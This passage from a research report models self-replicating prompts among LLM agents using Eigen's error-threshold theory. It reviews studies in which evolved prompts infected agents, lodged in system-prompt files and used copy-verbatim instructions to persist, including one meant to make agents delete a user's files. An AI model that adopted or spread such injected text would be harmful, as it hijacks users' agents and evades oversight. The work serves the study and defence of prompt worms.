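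Szilágyi and colleagues found that sets of random sequences tolerated far fewer errors than sets of the same size whose sequences shared a shape. The number of working variants matters less than whether a single error turns one into another. The same applies to text. There may be a thousand ways to say that ferns need water on Tuesdays, but they protect the note only if a host's typical mistakes produce one of them.

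A population keeps its function while its sequences change if the error rate is between the sequence threshold and the shape threshold. *Evolutionary Dynamics and Optimization* describes a simulation in which the sequence threshold was close to zero, while the shape held until an error rate of about 0.1. A lineage of restated notes would be in this range if later hosts still watered the ferns on Tuesdays and told their colleagues, even though no sentence of the original remained. Someone who searched the agents' files for the original text would wrongly conclude that the lineage had died out.

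Whether a paraphrase is an error thus depends on what the next reader does with the text. An agent watering plants needs only the content, but software that searches for the original sentence will not find a reworded one. Some parts of a text, such as a room number or a file name, must be copied exactly. A paraphrase can also cause errors in later copies. If a note asks for a word-for-word copy and a host changes this to "please share", the next reader may pass the note on just as eagerly but feel free to reword it, which leaves σ unchanged but raises u.

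A copy could also count as a success if it contains no more than a fixed number of mistakes. *Extended error threshold mechanism in quasispecies theory via population dynamics* (Velten, Pinheiro and Castro e Silva, 2024) extends Eigen's formula to replicators that tolerate some copying errors. If the fern note worked with any seven of its eight instructions, the retelling host would produce a working copy 94 percent of the time instead of 66 percent (own calculation). But the mistakes must be counted against the original note. If each host could drop one instruction from the version it received, the note could be empty after eight hops even though every hop counted as a success.

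### Slower notes that survive errors better

A text that tolerates errors can outcompete one that spreads faster. In *Evolution of mutational robustness*, Wilke and Adami (2003) calculate a strain's growth as its copying speed multiplied by the share of its offspring that are viable, which is σQ again. In their example, strain A copies itself 10 percent faster than strain B, but errors harm its offspring twice as often. B outgrows A once the mutation rate exceeds 0.48 per copy.

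The original experiment on "survival of the flattest", described in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), also used digital organisms. The experimenters evolved 40 pairs of populations, with one population in each pair mutating four times as often as the other. In 12 pairs, the type that had mutated less copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart, but it lost all 12 contests once the mutation rate was high enough. Wilke and Adami report that in two of these pairs the loser had copied itself more than ten times as fast. The robust programs had not become longer. They seem to have encoded the same information in a more fault-tolerant way, though Wilke and Adami say that nobody understood well how.

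An invented example for text compares two versions of the 400-token note. A polished version spreads three times as fast as its faulty copies, but every wrong token spoils it. A plain version spreads only 1.5 times as fast as its faulty copies, but nine out of ten errors leave it working. The polished version wins as long as hosts get fewer than about 1.9 tokens per thousand wrong. At three per thousand, each polished note leaves 0.9 working copies for every copy that a faulty note leaves, and each plain note leaves 1.3 (own calculations). Plain notes should therefore spread better among careless hosts, even if every host would choose the polished one when asked.

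### Hosts that copy exactly or rewrite everything

The formula Q = (1 − u)^L assumes that errors occur independently at each token. That fits a copyist who occasionally slips, but a language model may instead either reproduce a whole text or paraphrase it. If it copies exactly with probability c and otherwise rewrites everything, then Q = c for a text of any length, and the condition for persistence becomes σc > 1. If that holds, there is no length cap, and a text of 4,000 tokens persists as easily as one of 40.

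A mixture of the two seems more realistic. The host copies the prompt with probability c and makes occasional errors when it does. That gives Q = c(1 − u)^L and a maximum length of about ln(σc) / u. The table compares the three cases for σ = 3, u = 0.002 and c = 0.8 (own calculations, with invented figures). The prompt persists where Q is above 0.33.

| Copying model | Q at 100 tokens | Q at 400 tokens | Q at 1,000 tokens | Length cap | Master's share at 400 tokens |
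|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.14 | about 550 tokens | 17% |
| All or nothing | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | none | 70% |
| Mixed | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.11 | about 440 tokens | 4% |

These cases can have the same average error rate. Suppose the all-or-nothing host rewrites one copy in five and changes 40 percent of the tokens when it does. Its average error rate is then 8 percent per token. With u = 0.08, Eigen's formula predicts that practically no copy of a 400-token text will be exact, although four out of five are (own calculation).

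An experimenter could find out which case applies by having the same host copy texts of several lengths and plotting the logarithm of Q against L. Independent errors give a line that slopes down from zero, all-or-nothing copying gives a flat line, and the mixed case gives a line that slopes down from ln c. In the mixed case, two lengths would be enough to estimate both u and c. If the host copies 65.5 percent of 100-token texts and 35.9 percent of 400-token texts exactly, the drop between them gives u = 0.002, which then gives c = 0.8.

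Length may still matter, because c could depend on it. A host that reproduces a two-line note may summarise a two-page one. With σ = 3, the text is lost once it is long enough for c to fall below a third. The maximum length would then depend on the host's tendency to summarise, which Eigen's formula does not include.

Some rewrites still work. If r is the share that do, the fraction of working copies is c + r(1 − c), which has the same form as the formula that Takeuchi and colleagues rejected for RNA. With c = 0.8 and r = 0.66, it comes to 93 percent (own calculation). But the next host receives the rewritten version, which may have lost whatever made hosts copy the note exactly. In that case, c drops for all later hops, and later hosts tend to rewrite the note too.

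### Why selection does not keep cargo

So far all eight instructions have helped the fern note spread. Suppose instead that agents pass it on just as readily when the advice about ferns is wrong or missing. The six instructions about ferns are then cargo. They give the note no advantage, so for them σ = 1 and ln σ = 0. The cap ln σ / u is zero at any error rate, and selection maintains none of the cargo. Selection still maintains the other two instructions, with L = 2.

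Cargo can nevertheless last a while. With the retelling host, each instruction survives a hop with probability 0.95, so about half of all chains still carry a given instruction after 14 hops and a tenth after 45. After 20 hops, a note keeps about two of its six fern instructions on average, and only about one chain in 500 keeps all six. With the careful host, whose error rate is 1 percent per instruction, it would take 69 hops for half of the chains to lose a given instruction (own calculations). In a short experiment, slow decay could therefore easily look like stability.

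Cargo is lost faster if it makes hosts wary, because σ is then below 1 and notes without the cargo outcompete those with it. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that harmful content spread less readily than benign content. In some of their chains, a belief faded while the text around it kept spreading. Content stops being cargo if it helps the text spread. Their evolved prompts often presented the requested action as beneficial, and agents that accepted this justification were also more inclined to share the text.

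The argument assumes that a host can lose the cargo and keep the rest. An all-or-nothing host can't, because it either copies or rewrites the whole note. If rewritten notes spread poorly, selection for exact copies preserves the fern advice along with everything else, as long as σc > 1. Geneticists call a similar effect hitchhiking, in which a useless gene spreads because it sits next to a useful one. This protection lasts only until a rewrite happens to drop the cargo and keep all the parts that matter. That version spreads as fast as the original, and because hosts can lose the cargo again but rarely reinvent it, notes without it gradually take over.

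### An advantage that differs between hosts

In the two-class model, σ is a fixed property of the master sequence, but for prompts it depends heavily on the agent that reads them. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the same evolved texts on several models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread them even when they were in its own instruction file, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with a coding task often got distracted and forgot to pass the text on. Agents that believed they were on a social network trusted incoming messages less. A brief warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune.

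Where a host stores the text also matters. Most infected agents had written it into a file that the software loads into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any message. These agents infected the next one 55 percent of the time. Agents that had stored it in another file did so 17 percent of the time, mostly because they never brought it up in the next session. The first group had an advantage of about 3.2 over the second (own calculation). This advantage could arise even if the wording was identical, so a record of the text alone would not show it.

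σ depends on the mix of hosts, even if it has been measured perfectly for each one. Suppose half of all hosts are picky and adopt complete notes 60 percent of the time but faulty ones only 20 percent. The other half are indifferent and adopt either kind 10 percent of the time. Complete notes then succeed in 35 percent of encounters and faulty ones in 15 percent, so σ is 2.3. If nine tenths of hosts are indifferent, σ falls to 1.4, and at u = 0.002 the length cap falls from about 420 tokens to 155. The order of hosts matters too. If a lineage meets only picky hosts in one generation and only indifferent ones in the next, its advantages of 3 and 1 multiply to 3 over two hops, or about 1.7 per hop (own calculations, with invented figures).

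A warning that makes some hosts reject every version of a prompt reduces the number of copies without changing σ, so it can push a lineage towards extinction without bringing it closer to the error threshold.

Experiments that follow a single prompt measure how often it infects the next agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that if this happens with probability p, the prompt tends to spread exponentially when each agent meets more than 1/p others, which is about two at 55 percent and about six at 17 percent. This rule concerns the extinction threshold. To estimate σ, an experimenter would also have to release the faulty copies among the same hosts and measure how well they spread.

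### Hosts that repair the text

Back mutation made no difference in the simulations of Takeuchi and colleagues, but it mattered for the much shorter sequences that Szilágyi and colleagues studied, where the formula fitted well only after they added a correction for back mutation. Herrera-Martí compares the error threshold to the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism. In this comparison, back mutation acts like an outside magnetic field, which keeps the material partly magnetised above that temperature and blurs the transition.

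Language models tend to write familiar phrases in their usual form, because those phrases are common in their training data. If one host garbles "Please pass this note on" into "Pleas pass this note no", the next will probably correct it. But if a host changes "Tuesdays" to "Thursdays", no later host can restore the original, because nothing in the sentence shows which word came first. The rate of back mutation is therefore high for spelling, grammar and stock phrases and close to zero for arbitrary facts.

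To add this effect to the two-class model, let b be the chance that copying a faulty note restores the original. If the master's share is x in one generation, its share in the next is (σQx + b(1 − x)) / (1 + (σ − 1)x). With σ = 2 and Q = 0.4, the master sequence is past its threshold and would vanish without repair. If hosts repair 5 percent of faulty notes, it settles at about 13 percent of the population (own calculation).

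Repair keeps even cargo in circulation. With σ = 1, Q = 0.95 and b = 0.05, half of all notes carry the original phrase in the long run, although selection does not favor it. The population reaches that share from any starting point, even if no note contained the phrase at first. The difference between a population that started with the phrase and one that started without it shrinks by a tenth at every hop, so only 12 percent of it is left after 20 hops (own calculations). By then the phrase is still common mostly because the hosts tend to write it, so its presence in a note is weak evidence about the note's ancestors.

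## How much does a text change when models pass it on in their own words?

Most of the fidelities and error rates given so far are invented. Measured ones come from transmission chains, a method the psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced in 1932 to study how stories change in retelling. In a chain of language models, each model receives the previous model's output and an instruction from the experimenter. The experimenter repeats the instruction at every step, so copying errors cannot damage it, as they could if it were part of the text.

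### Drift in the early chains

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 hops with six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. They started from 20 texts (abstracts, news articles and social media comments) and ran each chain five times. The models had to either rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. Software scored every version for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

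For each score, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial one. A slope of 1 means differences between the starting texts persist, and a slope of 0 means all chains end at the same value. With a slope of 0.2, two texts that differ by ten points at the start differ by about two after 50 hops. The value the chains approach is called an attractor, and its strength is 1 minus the slope.

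Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to almost zero. Continuing a text produced stronger attractors than taking inspiration from it, and rephrasing produced the weakest. In one example, GPT-3.5 started with a furious message to a former friend about service in Vietnam. Over 50 hops, rephrasing turned it into a short, civil note that ended the friendship, while continuation turned it into a tribute to someone who had died.

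In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) looked at facts instead of tone. They had models of seven to nine billion parameters translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back 100 times. A judge model then checked the claims in each version against the original. Chains through French, German or Dutch lost little, while chains through Thai lost the most. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car. After 100 rounds through Thai, the item described a small car that had received compensation for hitting a rock and exploding. When each round passed through four other languages, the share of claims supported by the original had fallen to about 5 percent by the tenth round. Plain rephrasing of 30 news texts also lost facts steadily, and the loss had not levelled off after 100 rounds.

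### What an instruction to be accurate achieves

Mohamed and colleagues also compared three translation prompts: a bare request to translate, one with an added instruction to preserve all the original meaning, and one that also forbade adding, omitting or modifying any detail. More facts survived with stricter prompts. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, also helped. At a temperature near zero, factual accuracy slipped during the first two rounds and then stayed constant, while at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. This is probably because a model without randomness always gives the same output for the same input, so once a round returns the text unchanged, all later rounds will too.

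Perez and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked Llama 3 to make changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". When the model had more freedom to change the text, attractors were stronger for every property except length.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critique of how researchers simulate societies with language models, tested how the demand for accuracy affects the copying. In an earlier experiment, Liu and colleagues had told agents to pass a message on "as accurately as possible". The replication sent 20 texts down chains of 15 GPT-3.5 agents, five times each, under three instructions: relay accurately, merely relay, or relay as inaccurately as possible. The messages' similarity in meaning fell significantly faster without the demand for accuracy. If the reported coefficient of 0.011 is the extra loss per hop, the extra loss over 15 hops is about 0.16, on a scale where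 1 means identical (own calculation).

Chains with the plain instruction did not differ significantly from chains meant to be inaccurate, but the experiment could have missed a real difference. The estimated difference was 0.044, with a wide margin of error (P = 0.079).

### Chains of 2026 models

All the models in these experiments date from 2023 to 2024. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) ran chains on a much newer model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, and a small older one, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. Each text was a work briefing with twelve checkable facts, such as a ticket's owner, a deadline or a port number. At each of six hops, the model saw only the previous message and had to reissue the complete briefing. Some chains used free prose, some added an instruction to convey every fact and keep names, numbers and codes verbatim, and others used structured formats, such as JSON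 with six fixed fields.

DeepSeek's messages kept at least 97.3 percent of the facts after six hops in every format. With the precision instruction, they kept all 1,200 facts across 100 chains. Adding a task at each hop, to identify the most urgent item, made the messages 24 to 53 percent longer but changed fidelity by less than two percentage points. Qwen kept 61 to 82 percent of the facts, depending on the format, and did best with the precision instruction.

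A newer model can still lose most of a text. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, sent a 195-word news article through 100 hops of Gemini 3.0 Flash, with 100 repetitions. On average, 8.8 of the article's 26 details survived, and the text shrank to about 50 words. They asked each agent to share "the important parts" with the next, which implies leaving things out, while Zeng told the models to pass on everything. The models and texts also differed, so the two results are not a controlled comparison.

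Text drifts even in short chains when the models have to transform it. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a three-step pipeline that turned a technical product report into advertising copy. Drift was pervasive, and no agent had instructions to limit it.

Access to the original also affects how much information is lost. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), agents had to work out facts about an artificial world and hand them over in notes, which a program-based procedure graded fact by fact. All six models lost information. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries, and that loss disappeared when the agents wrote each summary from the original record. When a system keeps such a record and copies from it, every copy is one generation away from the original, so errors cannot accumulate.

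### From lost facts to a fidelity per hop

Zeng's data allow a rough estimate of the quantities in Eigen's formula, with the fact as the unit and L = 12. A fact counts as surviving if its exact wording still appears in the message. Facts that drop out of a briefing cannot come back, because their values are made up. If 87.3 percent of the facts remain after the first hop and 70.7 percent after the sixth, each fact survives each of the five hops in between with a probability of about 0.959. The error rate u is therefore about 4.1 percent, and the probability Q of copying all twelve facts is 0.959^12, or about 0.60.

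The table shows the same calculation for Qwen and for MiMo-v2.5-pro, a second strong model from 2026 that Zeng used to check the results (own calculations from Zeng's figures).

| Host and instruction | Facts after hop 1 | Facts after hop 6 | u per fact and hop | Q for 12 facts | σ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, free prose | 87.3% | 70.7% | 4.1% | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| Qwen, precision instruction | 94.7% | 81.5% | 3.0% | 0.70 | 1.4 |
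| Qwen, JSON | 84.2% | 80.0% | 1.0% | 0.88 | 1.1 |
| MiMo, free prose | 96.4% | 95.1% | 0.27% | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| MiMo, precision instruction | 99.9% | 99.5% | 0.08% | 0.99 | 1.01 |

With an advantage of 2, selection could maintain about 16 facts among hosts like Qwen that write free prose, and about 255 among hosts like MiMo. The MiMo figures are uncertain because Zeng's budget ran out during that run and the gap between 99.9 and 99.5 percent amounts to a handful of facts. DeepSeek lost nothing in 7,200 chances (1,200 facts over six hops), which is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.04 percent (own calculation, treating the chances as independent).

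Exact wording is also an imperfect measure, because it counts a harmlessly reworded fact as lost and can count a changed fact as kept. The second mistake was common in Qwen's messages, where a name could survive while the role attached to it changed.

The calculation also assumes that losses are independent. If they cluster, Q is higher than the table shows. All of Zeng's briefings had twelve facts, so the data can't show whether they do.

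The first hop does much more damage than the later ones. In free prose, Qwen lost 12.7 percent of the facts when it first restated the briefing and about 4 percent at each hop after that. One reason may be that a model copies text in its own style more easily than text in someone else's. Another may be that the most easily lost facts disappear first, so the remaining ones are more likely to survive.

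Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains support the second explanation. The city's name survived all 100 hops in every run, while hedged statements had a half-life of one hop. About two thirds of the details vanished within the first 20 hops, roughly 5 percent of the remaining details per hop, and almost none disappeared in the last 80. Averaging over the whole chain gives an error rate of 1.1 percent (own calculations). That figure describes neither phase, and it would set the cap far too high for a text that depends on its hedges.

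### Why similarity scores cannot replace Q

Many chain experiments report only how similar the final text is to the original, usually by comparing embeddings. In the news-article chains, similarity was still about 0.78 after 100 hops, although two thirds of the details had been lost. Treating 0.78 as a fidelity and taking its hundredth root would give 0.9975 per hop (own calculation), which would make the copying look almost perfect.

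Similarity mostly reflects the topic. "The office ferns need water on Thursdays" is very close to the original note but gives the wrong day, while a loose paraphrase with the right day may score lower and still work. The score is also an average, so it can't be used as the probability Q. A mean of 0.9 could come from ten slightly altered copies that all work, or from nine perfect copies and one useless one, and Q differs between these cases. The replication in *The PIMMUR Principles* measured only similarity, so it shows that the instruction matters but doesn't give an error rate.

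Checking facts is better, but the direction of the check matters. Mohamed and colleagues measured the share of claims in the new text that the original supported, so a text that had shrunk to one supported sentence would score 100 percent. For a replicator, the relevant measure is the share of the original's working parts that the copy still contains.

### Do the errors have a direction?

In Eigen's model, errors are random, so lineages diverge and almost never return to an earlier sequence. The attractors that Perez and colleagues found suggest that models' changes are not random, but random damage could produce some of them. For example, toxic words are rare, so changing words at random would also make an insult milder.

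Some changes are harder to explain by chance. Ghafouri and Ferrara had models pass on a text that described three views on data privacy and contained no lists. After 100 hops, the versions had, on average, more than one numbered or bulleted list and fewer than one of the three views. Random errors could explain the lost views but not the added lists. In another test, ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. Their assertiveness scores started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale and all ended near 4.4.

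The clearest test compares a model's changes with random ones. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite modify short programs that steer an agent around a grid. Each modified program became the input for the next step, for 300 steps. They accepted every valid change, so there was no selection. They tried 50 wordings of the instruction on three starting programs, which made 150 chains. In another 150 chains, a conventional algorithm replaced a random part of the program at each step.

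The random algorithm visited about 270 different programs per chain, with 143 different structures. (Two programs share a structure if they differ only in details such as "left" for "right".) The median chain with the language model visited about ten structures. In 87 percent of the chains, the model visited fewer than 20, so more than 93 percent of the steps in those chains repeated an earlier structure. Many chains ended up alternating between two programs, much as *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* found for repeated paraphrasing.

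Such a cycle makes Q hard to measure. No program in it matches its parent, so counting exact copies gives a fidelity of zero. Yet each program matches its grandparent, and the chain could preserve both versions indefinitely. Back mutation, which is negligible in Eigen's model, happens here at every other step.

The strength of the effect depended on the wording in ways that are hard to predict. When prompted for "a small mutation", 30 chains visited 1.7 structures on average. When prompted for "exploratory modifications", the chains explored about as widely as the random algorithm. Results also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs and one structure in 300 steps, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs and 225 structures. Gurkan and colleagues ran each model comparison only once per instruction, so the ranking is tentative.

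These models were told to change the program, whereas a model that garbles a note is usually trying to preserve it. The experiment therefore measures where changes lead, not how often they occur. It also used only one small programming language. Still, its results agree with those of the prose chains, and together they make random errors a poor default assumption for language models.

The bias does not repair arbitrary facts. Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one after the third hop of Qwen's chains, then ran the chains for three more hops. The wrong name survived in 83 to 100 percent of these chains, depending on the format, and the correct name survived in 86 to 100 percent of the unaltered ones. The replacement did not detectably damage the other eleven facts.

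Different models can also change texts in different ways. In the chains of Perez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts and GPT-4o-mini tended to lengthen them. When Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B took turns, the attractor often lay between those of the two models, but not always, so measurements on each model alone may not predict where a mixed lineage will settle.

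## Does an instruction to copy verbatim keep a prompt intact?

Unlike the texts in transmission chains, a self-replicating prompt has to carry its own copying instruction. The sentence "Copy this note word for word" may protect the rest of a note, but only as long as hosts copy that sentence too. Papadopoulos and colleagues have the most direct evidence on this, because they let texts spread among agents and recorded what was left after 10 or 20 hops.

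### Pairs of agents with nothing but their files

In one of two experiments, a small team of agents worked on a shared coding project. One agent was infected from the start and could only message the others. Much of the spread came directly from that agent, so many copies were only one hop from the original. The text spread less when the experimenters restricted contact between agents so that it had to pass through more hops. Inexact copying matters little in such a team, and two of the texts that emerged included an instruction to pass the idea on in the reader's own words.

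In the other experiment, the chain, agents met in pairs. Each agent had its own isolated computer with an empty memory file and a file of standing instructions, which the software loaded into the system prompt. The agents had ten turns each, in which they could exchange messages, edit their files or ignore each other. Then the software wiped their contexts, and only the files carried over to the next session.

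To start a chain, the experimenters put the text into one agent's instruction file and ran its meeting N times in parallel, each time with a new, uninfected partner. A judge model read the messages and the partner's files and decided whether the partner was infected. Uninfected partners dropped out, and the infected ones split the next N meetings equally. With N = 10 and two infected partners, each infected partner had five meetings. Keeping N fixed stopped the number of meetings from growing exponentially. The experimenters used the share of infected partners at each hop to estimate the infection rate.

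### Beliefs that faded while the text kept spreading

The six starting texts, all from the coding experiment, promoted beliefs ranging from a love of whales to the supremacy of one country or of AI. Two failed to infect even the first partner, and the whale text had trouble spreading past a few hops. The other three reached the tenth hop.

The judge in this test did not require the belief to be present, and the experimenters measured it separately. They asked infected agents questions that would bring it out, and a judge scored the answers from 0 (no trace) to 2 (clear adoption). The three surviving texts scored low, and their scores tended to fall with each hop.

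Papadopoulos and colleagues then searched for texts that did better in the chain itself. An automated procedure tested candidates over two hops, kept those that spread with their belief intact, and had a language model write new variants of them. Some of the resulting texts preserved most of their belief over ten hops. Others lost their belief, but their infection rate did not fall. One lineage began as a call to defend the rights of AI systems and ended as an appeal for agents to take one another seriously, with no position on rights. Another began as a text about American dominance and ended as one about the agents' dependence on their operating system.

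The belief therefore did not help these lineages replicate, and selection did nothing to preserve it. It also decayed in a particular direction, as in the chains of Perez and colleagues. Agents were reluctant to overwrite their original standing instructions, so they merged the new text with them, and the result took on the helpful tone of the originals. When agents retold the message in their own words, they tended to shorten it and make it easier for themselves to accept.

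The search was also a poor measure of durability because it tested texts over only two hops. A belief with an 80 percent chance of surviving each hop has a 64 percent chance of surviving two hops, but only an 11 percent chance of surviving ten (own calculation). This may be why many texts that scored well in the search lost their belief in longer chains.

### Texts that ask for an exact copy

One remedy the search found was a text that tells its host to reproduce all or part of it word for word. Papadopoulos and colleagues compare such texts to quines, computer programs that print their own source code. The discovery is less surprising than it would be in biology, where Eigen's molecules mutate blindly. The model that wrote the variants was given transcripts of earlier runs, which showed messages getting diluted, so it could propose the obvious fix.

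The same kind of instruction appeared in a second group of texts, designed to cause an action instead of a belief. The four actions ranged from saving an advertisement in a text file to deleting a user's files. For these texts, the judge required the partner's files to reflect both the content and the request to spread it. The infection rate dropped a little at the second hop, mostly because agents merged the text with their original instructions, and then stayed roughly level. Agents usually kept the wording unchanged, which Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute to the copy instruction.

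That explanation is plausible and fits the finding in *The PIMMUR Principles* that a demand for accuracy slows the loss of meaning. But the study did not compare the same text with and without the copy instruction. The action texts also differed from the belief texts in other ways, such as describing a concrete task, which is easier to restate than a worldview. In addition, the judge discarded agents whose files had lost the content.

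The study did separate the effects of selection from the habits of the model that wrote the variants in one respect. The same themes kept recurring in the successful texts, such as resonance, persistence, consciousness and official-sounding "protocols". When the experimenters asked the model for new texts that had never competed, resonance appeared in 29 percent of them, compared with 22 percent of the evolved texts, and protocols appeared in 85 percent, compared with 93 percent. Most of the themes evidently came from the model rather than from selection. Removing them made the harmful beliefs spread less well on average, but other texts spread without them.

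### What changed over twenty hops

To look for mutations, Papadopoulos and colleagues ran the four action texts for 20 hops, with 20 meetings at each hop. Between hops they deleted every file except the standing instructions, so the text could survive only there. They called this setup very artificial, but it left a single file to compare. They measured similarity as the share of six-word sequences in a late copy that also occur in the original.

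All four texts reached the twentieth hop. In two of them, altered versions appeared but soon died out, and most surviving copies were identical to the original. The other two drifted. One settled early at a low similarity to the original because its copies had kept only part of it. The other split into two groups, one that no longer shared any of the original wording and one that moved away from it slowly.

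In a 300-word text, ten scattered wrong words would lower the score by about 20 points (own calculation), but a copy that had lost half its sentences and kept the rest intact would still score 100 percent. The low scores of the shortened text therefore suggest that its hosts also added or reworded a good deal.

The two stable texts allow a rough estimate of copying fidelity. If altered copies spread just as well as exact ones, Q must be at least 0.97 for more than half of the lineages to be intact after 20 hops. If exact copies spread twice as well, the balance formula of the two-class model gives an intact share above one half for any Q over 0.75. For texts of roughly 350 words with independent errors, these values correspond to one wrong word in about 10,000 and one in about 1,200 (own calculations). The experiment doesn't show which is closer, because nobody measured how well altered copies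 of these texts spread at each hop compared with exact ones.

Variants can also die out by chance. If half of the 20 partners become infected at each hop, only ten agents carry the text forward. A new variant that is neither better nor worse than the rest has a nine in ten chance of eventually disappearing (own calculation). The loss of variants is therefore not by itself evidence that selection removed them.

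Some variants showed early signs of adaptation. The experimenters sorted the texts from the twentieth hop into strains and tested each strain in 50 new meetings. For two of the texts, some strains infected more partners than the original did. Their changes included softer wording and a growing list of the agents that had carried the text. But with 50 meetings per strain, two infection rates near 50 percent have to differ by about 20 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation (own calculation), and picking the best of several strains makes a lucky result more likely.

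One late version of the advertisement text contained a new section telling readers that they could rewrite or abandon it. In Eigen's terms, this section raised the lineage's error rate. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that the extra variation might have helped the lineage adapt. The variation would also speed up the loss of whatever made the text successful, and the run was too short to show which effect is stronger.

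### Copies that stay in a file

Even an exact copy spreads only if its host passes it on. Agents that kept the text in the system-prompt file spread it far better than agents that kept it elsewhere, and the table shows why for the action texts. The last column, calculated for this report, excludes meetings in which the infected agent failed to pass the text on.

| Where the text was stored | Share of infected agents | Partner infected | Agent did not pass it on | Partner did not adopt it | Adopted when passed on |
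|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent's instructions, placed by the experimenters | – | 61% | 1% | 38% | 62% |
| System-prompt file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% | 71% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% | 55% |

Partners adopted the text at fairly similar rates once they had received it. The large difference was in whether the agent brought it up at all. An agent that woke with no memory and found the text in an ordinary file often overlooked or dismissed it. Belief texts could be an exception, because in one lineage that Papadopoulos and colleagues describe, extra files shared verbatim carried the belief just as well.

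Where a prompt is stored works like an advantage, but it may not be heritable. A partner that receives the same text from a "wrong" file can still save it in the "right" one. Selection cannot build on the advantage unless the partner copies the storage habit along with the text.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes the same kind of loss among agents that hand documents to one another, in a setup where nothing restores the text between hops. Agents that already had the text in memory left it out of 32 percent of the documents they wrote at the first hop and about 65 percent at the second and third. After a correction for chains that ran out of agents, 38 percent of runs infected a first agent, 30 percent a second, 12 percent a third and 5 percent a fourth. At an omission rate of 65 percent, an agent has to write about three documents for one to contain the text (own calculation). These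 omissions push a lineage towards extinction, however faithful the remaining copies are. Fidelity is a separate problem, and in *AgentWorm* (2026) it depended on the route. Files carried the text almost perfectly over any number of hops, while text that the model had to write out degraded until it stopped spreading.

### An instruction that can lose itself

In a small model (own calculation, with invented figures), the office note about ferns now begins with "Copy this note word for word". While that sentence is there, hosts copy the whole note exactly 98 percent of the time. Otherwise, a host restates the note and drops the sentence. From then on, every host restates the note, and each piece of fern advice has a 95 percent chance of surviving each hop.

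| Hops | Advice survives without the instruction | Advice survives with it | Instruction still present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 86% | 67% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 21% | 13% |

The instruction greatly delays the loss but doesn't prevent it, because nothing in this model favours notes that still have the instruction. Selection could easily maintain the instruction, since at a fidelity of 98 percent the exact note needs to spread only about 1.02 times as fast as the restated ones. Whether it has that advantage depends on whether restating a note makes it spread more slowly. In the belief chains, diluted texts spread as well as intact ones, so the advantage was close to zero. The advantage could be large if persuading the next host depends on the exact wording, as it may have for some of the action texts.

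The instruction also makes the text easier to recognise. Every text that spread well in the chain included an open request to pass it on, which is exactly what agents are warned about in the short warning on self-spreading ideas. Papadopoulos and colleagues repeated their search on one model, against agents that had received the warning. After 15 generations and more than 150 candidates, no text had spread beyond a single hop. An instruction that raises Q can therefore lower the number of copies each host makes, so a lineage could move closer to extinction even as it moves away from the error threshold.

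The design of the chain makes copying look more reliable than it is. Suppose 30 percent of the agents that adopt a text write it down so badly that it could not spread again. The judge rejects these agents, and the next hop starts only from the others. However long the chain runs, every agent that carries it forward has a working copy, even though Q for a working copy is only 0.7. The bad copies show up only as a lower infection rate, mixed in with refusals and forgetting. In the action chains, the judge also removed agents whose files no longer reflected the content, so the experiment selected for cargo in a way that a real network might not.

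The fixed number of meetings also protects weak lineages. A text that infects only 20 percent of partners has a 79 percent chance of lasting 20 hops, because the experimenters provide 20 new partners at every hop, even if only one infected agent is left to meet them. In a network where each agent meets two others, each infected agent would infect 0.4 others on average, and the same text would soon die out (own calculations). Reaching the last hop therefore shows that a text can be copied repeatedly, but the infection rate is needed to tell whether it would spread.

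Eigen's formula mainly predicts a limit on length, but none of these experiments varied the length of a text while holding the rest constant. The four action texts do differ in length, and the two that drifted were the longest and the shortest (own rough count), so length alone does not explain which ones stayed intact. Four texts with different contents cannot show much more than that. The stable infection rates fit an all-or-nothing copier, for which length does not matter, but they also fit a copier with a very low error rate per word, which would fail on a much longer text.

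### A simulated social network and a real one

Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a local imitation of Moltbook and let six agents fill it with posts. A new agent then read the site, where the newest post contained the text. If the agent saved the text in its files, the experimenters wiped its context, moved the site forward by two hours and waited to see what it would post. The next agent started from that post.

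An extensive search found no text that infected a second agent. Blank standing instructions did not help, and neither did a harmless message. Agents distrusted posts more than direct messages, and the other posts on the site distracted them. When an infected agent wrote its own post, it diluted the text. One harmless text asked newcomers to create a small file, note the custom and welcome the next arrival. The infected agent responded with a meditation on what it means to arrive somewhere, which mentioned the custom but no longer asked anyone to follow it.

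The harmless text gave only a rough model for the welcome and invited each agent to write its own, so its failure is little evidence of how a verbatim-copy instruction would do on a social network. The one partial success came from letting software overwrite the agent's instruction file. With one model, this spread the text over a single hop about 60 percent of the time. The experimenters didn't test further hops.

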